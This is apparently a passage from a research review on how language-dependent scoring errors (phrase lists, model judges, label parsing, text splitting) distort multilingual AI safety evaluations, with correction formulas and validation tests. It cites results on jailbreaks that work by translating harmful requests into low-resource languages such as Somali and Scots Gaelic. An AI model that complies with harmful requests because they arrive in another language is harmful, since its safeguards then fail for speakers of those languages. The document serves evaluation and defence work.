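Model judges often receive instructions in English even when the responses they assess are in another language. Fu and Liu used an English prompt that named the language of the answer, because earlier work had found that this performed better. Such a prompt can still contain English-centric assumptions about the task. For example, a rubric that illustrates refusal with "sorry I cannot help with that" gives a judge little guidance on a Farsi reply that changes the subject without openly refusing. Vij and colleagues recommend testing several judge models, prompt languages and phrasings before relying on one.

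The content of a response may influence a judge in other ways. In the Farsi test, the judge rejected a story about a character called Perto who defends a town with illegal ammunition, because the story "implicitly endorses the use of illegal weapons". It accepted an English story about a character called Caleb who did the same. The Canadian evaluators suspected cultural bias, since Perto is an Afghan name. But the stories also differed in language and text, so this one pair isn't enough to establish the cause.

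Text processing before the judge can bring back the errors described earlier, since a judge can't assess a sentence that a splitter has dropped.

After the judge replies, a program has to convert its answer into a label, often by searching for a word. The label pairs in three of these studies show how easily this could go wrong:

| Study | Labels | Does a substring search for the first also match the second? | Does a whole-word search? |
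|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Liu | correct / incorrect | yes | no |
| Vij and colleagues | acceptable / unacceptable | yes | no |
| Bell and colleagues | toxic / not toxic | yes | yes |

A judge may also answer in the language of the response, even when instructed to use English labels. In Chinese, 正确 ("correct") occurs inside 不正确 ("incorrect"), so a substring search can confuse the two, and a whole-word search in Python finds neither within a longer sentence. In Turkish, *doğru değil* ("not correct") begins with *doğru* ("correct"), so a program that reads only the first word records the opposite verdict.

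A stricter program accepts only an exact label in a fixed position and records everything else as missing. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* treats unreadable verdicts this way. Labels such as A and B make misreading less likely, but the share of missing verdicts could still vary between languages, so testers need to report it.

### How often researchers check their judges

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that use model judges in multilingual or less-resourced settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language. In two, they checked only consistency, and in the other eight they reported no direct check.

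The survey's safety research did worse than the rest, with three of the four papers on safety or toxicity including no direct check of the judge. Four papers are too few to describe the field, and the survey misses much of the work discussed above because it covers only one archive up to November 2025.

A paper that checked its judge against human ratings may have done so only in English. For example, the survey describes a judge that rates dialogue quality in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but its developers compared it with human ratings only in English. Fifteen of the 33 papers relied on judges from a single model family, so a weakness of that family in a language such as Bengali would affect all their results in that language.

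The survey recommends comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a sample from every target language and documenting who the human labellers are. A modest sample can reveal large errors. If a judge finds 90 of 100 human-labelled refusals in Thai, a 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%. This would rule out a sensitivity as low as the 44% seen in the Japanese test, but it would not show that the judge works as well in Thai as in a language where it finds 94 of 100.

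## How far preprocessing errors explain gaps between languages

If a detector finds nearly all of a model's refusals in English but fewer than half in Thai, the model will look less cautious in Thai even if it refuses equally often in both languages. Published gaps between languages could therefore come partly or wholly from the scoring. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Evaluation tools contain steps whose results depend on the language of the text.
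2. These steps make more errors in some languages than in others.
3. Researchers rarely correct the rates they report for these errors.
4. The errors are large compared with the reported gaps.

All four have to hold for the same study, because a large error in one tool does not explain a gap that researchers measured with another.

### A model of the error

Let *r* be the true refusal rate, *s* the detector's sensitivity (the share of refusals it catches) and *c* its specificity (the share of other responses it correctly leaves alone). The reported refusal rate *q* is then:

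*q* = *s*·*r* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)

Here *s*·*r* is the share of responses that are refusals and that the detector catches, and (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*) is the share that it wrongly labels as refusals. In this invented example, a model refuses 80% of requests in both languages:

| | English | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate (*r*) | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity (*s*) | 95% | 40% |
| Specificity (*c*) | 98% | 98% |
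| Refusals caught | 76.0% | 32.0% |
| Other responses mislabelled | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Reported refusal rate (*q*) | 76.4% | 32.4% |

The 44-point gap comes entirely from the detector. If the detector's specificity is the same in both languages, the false gap equals the difference in sensitivity multiplied by the true refusal rate. The same detector would produce a gap of only 5.5 points for a model that refuses 10% of requests, so the error is largest for the models that refuse most.

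The same detector could also reverse a real difference. If the model refused 50% of requests in English and 90% in Thai, the reported rates would be 48.5% and 36.2%. A detector that is equally poor in both languages shrinks a real gap but doesn't create one. If the detector had its Thai error rates in both languages, a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as 7.6 points.

A tester who knows the error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

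*r* = (*q* + *c* − 1)/(*s* + *c* − 1)

For Thai, this gives (0.324 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.40 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.304/0.38, or 80%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges, estimating *s* and *c* from human-labelled responses.

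The correction divides by *s* + *c* − 1, known as Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags refusals and other responses at the same rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) therefore requires a nonzero *J*. An English phrase list applied to responses written entirely in Thai has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so *J* is 0. The measured refusal rate is 0% whatever the model does, and the correction becomes zero divided by zero.

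When *J* is small but not zero, the formula gives an answer that may be worthless. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows in proportion to 1/*J*². Suppose a tester scores 500 responses in each language and estimates *s* and *c* from 100 human-labelled refusals and 100 other responses. With a true refusal rate of 80% and a specificity of 98%, the approximate margins of error are:

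| Sensitivity | *J* | Reported rate | Corrected rate, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.93 | 76.4% | 80% ± 5 points |
| 40% | 0.38 | 32.4% | 80% ± 23 points |
| 7% | 0.05 | 6.0% | 80% ± 91 points |

The formula also can't correct for a difference in definitions, one of the two obstacles to comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. If Korean annotators count evasive replies as refusals and English annotators don't, *r* means something different in each language, and the two rates can't be compared even after correction.

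### Where the errors enter and how much they vary

Language-dependent steps are easy to find in published work. *SafeInt* (2025), a paper on a jailbreak defence, includes a measure based entirely on English refusal phrases, although some of its test prompts are translated into Chinese and five other languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri gave each language its own phrase list but limited responses in every language to 256 tokens. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that its refusal classifier measured higher refusal rates in African languages, and suggests that a longer input window, which cuts off less text, may be part of the reason.

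The evidence that error rates differ by language is strongest for word lists and model judges. Most detections by Meta's toxicity list were false in simplified Chinese, but none were false in Spanish. The judge in the government institutes' joint exercise disagreed with annotators far more often in Japanese than in English. The way matching works implies that error rates for refusal phrase lists also differ by language, but Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's audit can't confirm this because it pools all its languages.

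Garg and colleagues checked the same judge in five Indian languages by having a native speaker of each language review 320 of its refusal labels. Agreement was κ = 0.56 in Telugu, compared with 0.85 (Tamil) to 0.91 (Hindi) in the other four languages. The Telugu reviewer disagreed with 68 labels, or 21%. If all 68 were errors of the same kind, such as refusals labeled as compliance, they would shift the refusal rate in that sample by 21 percentage points. But four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements, so the cause may be a few awkward requests or translations rather than a general weakness of the judge in Telugu.

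Garg and colleagues also compared the judge with another model, GPT-6 Luna, and the two agreed closely in every language, including Telugu (κ of at least 0.86). Two models can evidently make the same mistake that a native speaker notices, so a high κ between them is weak evidence that either is right. The human check is also limited, because each language had only one reviewer, who could see the judge's label.

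### How recent studies check their scores

Fourteen multilingual safety studies from 2025 and 2026 give a rough picture of current practice. They aren't a random sample, and studies that describe their checks are easier to find, so actual practice is probably worse than in this sample.

Only three of the 14 use phrase lists: *SafeInt*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's benchmark, and *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), which combines a keyword list with a model judge. Wang and colleagues translated responses into English and ran a trained classifier on the translations. The other ten use model judges, usually alongside some human labels.

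Seven of the studies compare automatic labels with human ones separately for each language: those by Vij and colleagues, Chang and colleagues, and Garg and colleagues, as well as *IndicSafe* (2026), *IndicSafeEval* (2026), *BabelSafe* (2026) and *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models that also accept images. Four more studies, including *AfriGuard* and Dahir's comparison of English and Somali in *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), give only a figure pooled across languages.

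| Study | Human-labelled responses | Agreement with automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | about 60 in each of 9 languages | κ from 0.77 to 0.97 |
| Garg and colleagues | 320 in each of 5 languages | κ from 0.56 to 0.91 |
| *IndicSafeEval* | a sample in each of 3 languages | κ from 0.81 to 0.84 |
| *IndicSafe* | 3,000 in total | κ of 0.63, averaged over languages |
| *Lingua-SafetyBench* | a sample in each of 10 languages | 93.4% on average |
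| *BabelSafe* | 20 in each of 13 language settings | 72.6% on average |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 50 in each of 12 languages | κ of 0.68, pooled |
| *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* | 185 in total | κ of 0.92 and 0.95 for two judges on refusal, pooled |
| *AfriGuard* | 350 in total | over 87%, pooled |
| Dahir | 74 in total | κ of 1.00, pooled |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between annotators rather than faulty labels. In *BabelSafe*, ten annotators judged each response, and 72.6% of their individual judgements matched the dataset's label.

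Wang and colleagues checked their translated prompts by translating them back into English. This helps show that the models received equivalent requests, but it doesn't measure errors in labelling the responses.

Agreement figures are also not enough to correct a rate. Suppose ten of 100 responses are refusals and a detector agrees with people on 93 of the 100. Its sensitivity is 30% if all seven errors are missed refusals, but 100% if they are all false detections. A reader needs to know the number of each type of error in each language.

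Studies rarely correct for the judge's errors. Vij and colleagues come closest, because their published rates use the human label wherever it differs from the judge's. Garg and colleagues took every refusal label from one judge, and *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* kept its automatic labels after the human audit. According to Fiedler, it has become common to report a judge's results without correction or confidence intervals.

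### How large the errors are beside the gaps

Nguyen and colleagues found a case in which the choice of scoring method reverses the result. They translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, sent them to three models and translated the responses back into English. They then scored the responses in three ways. Averaged over the models, the attack success rates were:

| Scoring method | Original English requests | Requests in the four languages |
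|---|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase | 12.7% | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 1.3% | 62.7% |
| Model judge | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Translating a request makes an attack more than seven times as likely to succeed under phrase matching, but less likely to succeed under the model judge's scoring. The researchers reviewed 50 responses from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

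The phrase list was applied to English text here, so the language of its entries can't explain the 96.0%. The error comes from treating every response without a refusal as harmful, which causes more errors in languages that a model handles badly. The experiment has two other limitations. Each translated request had four chances to succeed, one per language, while the English request had one. Nobody had checked the judge against human labels in this setting, so its 2.7% may be too low.

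Dahir's Somali results separate refusal from harm more clearly. He sent four models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, and a Claude model labelled each response as refused, complied or unclear. The "unclear" label covered gibberish, off-topic text and text in an unrelated language.

| Model | Not refused, English | Not refused, Somali | Complied, English | Complied, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
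| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 93% | 0% | 12% |
| Aya 23 8B | 17% | 95% | 17% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4% | 75% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 40% | 0% | 10% |

A tool that counted every response without a refusal as a successful attack would report gaps of 40 to 93 points. Actual compliance ranges from 12 points higher in Somali to 13 points lower. Dahir, a native speaker, read the 30 Somali responses labelled as compliance and found that only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, all nine from Gemma.

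The drop in refusals is still real. Dahir's labels matched the judge's on all 74 responses he compared, although he notes that most were easy to classify. A model that refuses in English and writes nonsense in Somali behaves differently in the two languages, but reporting a 93% attack success rate would greatly exaggerate the danger.

Published rates can also limit how much of a gap the scoring could explain. In the error formula, *q* is a weighted average of *s* and 1 − *c*. If a detector reports a refusal rate of 92%, its sensitivity on those responses must be at least 92%, unless it also labels nearly every other response a refusal. Wang and colleagues' compliance rates correspond to these refusal rates:

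| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.6% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.1% | 70.8% |

If Llama had refused equally often in both languages, translation and the classifier together would have detected only about 72% of its Korean refusals. They detected at least 92% of Gemma's. If they did equally well on Llama's, Llama's true refusal rate in Korean was at most 77%, and at least about 21 of the 27 points between English and Korean are real. The scoring could explain more of the gap if Llama's refusals were harder to translate or classify than Gemma's.

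The same study reports a compliance rate of 82.9% for Llama in Yoruba. The study's classifier labelled responses only as refusal or compliance, so this figure could include many unintelligible responses like those Llama produced in Somali.

### Gaps that remain under human labelling

Gaps between languages persist when people do the labelling, which is the most direct objection to the argument. In the joint exercise, human annotators found that both models were usually somewhat less safe outside English, with acceptability rates within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. In Japanese, the judge disagreed with the annotators often enough to create or hide a gap of that size, but the published rates don't depend on the judge.

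Vij and colleagues also examined prompts whose English and non-English responses received different labels. They attribute over 80% of these mismatches to real differences in what the models said in each language, and the rest to subjective differences between evaluators.

This figure compares human labels with other human labels, so it doesn't show that 80% of a gap in automatic scores is real. Differences in content don't always favour English. The Cantonese evaluators found unacceptable responses about equally often in the two languages, even though most mismatches came from differences in content. On privacy, English did worse than the best other language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

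Chang and colleagues found a gap in refusal rates between languages that was too large for scoring errors to explain. They asked seven models to write an apology to a controlling partner. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every time in all nine languages, while the other five models refused 70.0% of the requests in English and 20.4% in Chinese. Compared with the labels native speakers agreed on, the automatic labels overstated refusals by about 2 percentage points across the nine languages.

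Scoring errors could explain the whole gap only if the scoring missed about 70% of these five models' Chinese refusals but detected all of those from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap is also concentrated in particular models. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused 84% of the requests in English and 2% in Chinese, while Llama 4 Maverick refused 89% in English and 50% in Chinese.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested whether a prefix mentioning a supreme court makes small models refuse more often. For one model, Apertus, the effect was much weaker in German than in French. To rule out a detection error, the researchers read the German responses that the keyword list and the judge had not labelled as refusals, and confirmed that Apertus had complied.

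### Model judges in place of phrase lists

The sample of 14 studies suggests that many researchers no longer rely on phrase lists, and errors caused by word endings or missing spaces matter much less in their studies. But some large experiments still use phrase lists. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* uses one as its primary measure for about 215,000 responses and reports a model judge's results alongside it.

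A judge can also introduce more errors in one language than in another. Claude's safety filter left 34 of Dahir's 800 responses unlabelled, so he labelled them himself. Twelve were refusals in English and two were refusals in Somali. If he had counted missing labels as non-refusals, the average refusal rate would have fallen by 3 points in English and half a point in Somali. Those changes are tiny compared with the gaps he found, but they would matter in a study reporting a 5-point difference.

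### Comparing models within one language

Using the same detector to compare two models in Turkish does not cancel out the detector's errors. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by *J*, which makes it too small. In that case, a useful detector still ranks the models correctly, which is enough for testers who only want to know which one is safer.

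The errors don't cancel if the models refuse in different styles. Suppose a Turkish phrase list detects 90% of model A's refusals but only 50% of model B's, with no false detections. If A refuses 60% of requests and B refuses 80%, the measured refusal rates are 54% for A and 40% for B, so A appears more cautious than B even though it refuses less often.

Correcting both models with the same error rates can make matters worse. In the Japanese part of the joint exercise, where the judge missed a larger share of Model 1's refusals than of Model 2's, a shared correction would have had this effect:

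| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 38% | 56% | 18 points |
| Judge, uncorrected | 17% | 38% | 21 points |
| Judge, both corrected with Model 2's sensitivity | 25% | 56% | 31 points |

Correcting both models' rates with Model 2's sensitivity of 67% makes Model 2's rate accurate, but it leaves the other model's rate too low and moves the difference between the two rates further from its true value.

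Fiedler found a more extreme case with judges that marked answers to exam questions. On biology questions, a judge based on Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. Comparing the two models on these questions with the same error rates for both gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before assuming that one set of human labels will work for all of them.

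### Tests for a given tool

A tester can find many of these faults before running a full evaluation. Each early test should cover every language in the study and run text through the whole process, including any translation, cutting and reading of the judge's verdict.

| Test | Result to expect | Fault that another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Score a text against itself | the maximum score | the tool deletes or ignores some characters |
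| Score one response in two encodings, or with straight and curly apostrophes | the same label | missing normalisation |
| Count words and sentences in a short passage | close to a native speaker's count | a splitter that doesn't suit the language |
| Plant known refusals | nearly all detected, at similar rates in each language | missing phrases, poor translation or a narrow definition |
| Pair "I can help" with "I cannot help" | only "I cannot help" labelled a refusal | list entries that leave out the negation |
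| Send harmless requests | relevant answers in the right language | a model that can't handle the language |
| Count missing scores and cut-off responses | few, and similar in each language | splitting errors, failed verdicts or low token limits |

Scoring a text against itself would expose a ROUGE tokenizer that deletes Japanese characters. Counting missing scores would have drawn attention to the Ragas answer that produced no statements.

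Native speakers should write some of the planted refusals, including polite and indirect ones, and take others from real model responses. Some should come at the end of a long answer, where a token limit could cut them off or a judge that focuses on the opening could miss them. If a detector finds all 50 planted refusals in a language, its sensitivity is probably above 94% for similar refusals. Its sensitivity could still be much lower for a model that refuses in other ways.

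Harmless requests are useful for checking whether a model can answer ordinary questions in a language. If it can't, its safety score mostly measures its competence in that language. Dahir sent each model in his study 50 harmless requests in Somali and marked the answers himself. Gemma's answers were on topic 62% of the time, Aya's 22%, Llama's 6% and Qwen's never. Aya also refused 34% of the requests.

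Planted examples can't replace human labels on responses from the actual evaluation. The labelled sample should include both responses that the detector labelled as refusals and responses that it didn't. Checking only flagged responses, as Kashif and colleagues did, can't show how many refusals a filter missed.

In the Thai example, the detector labels 32.4% of responses as refusals. Suppose a native speaker reads 100 of those responses and 100 of the others, and finds 99 refusals in the first group and 71 in the second. The estimated refusal rate is then 0.324 × 0.99 + 0.676 × 0.71, or about 80%.

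The margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 23 points for the correction formula with the same number of human labels. This method also works when *J* is close to zero, because it doesn't divide by *J*. But the tester has to repeat it for each model and language, so a study of five models in ten languages would need 10,000 labels at this sample size. Annotators should work without seeing the automatic label, and at least two should read some of the same responses, so that the tester can tell a faulty detector from an ambiguous response.
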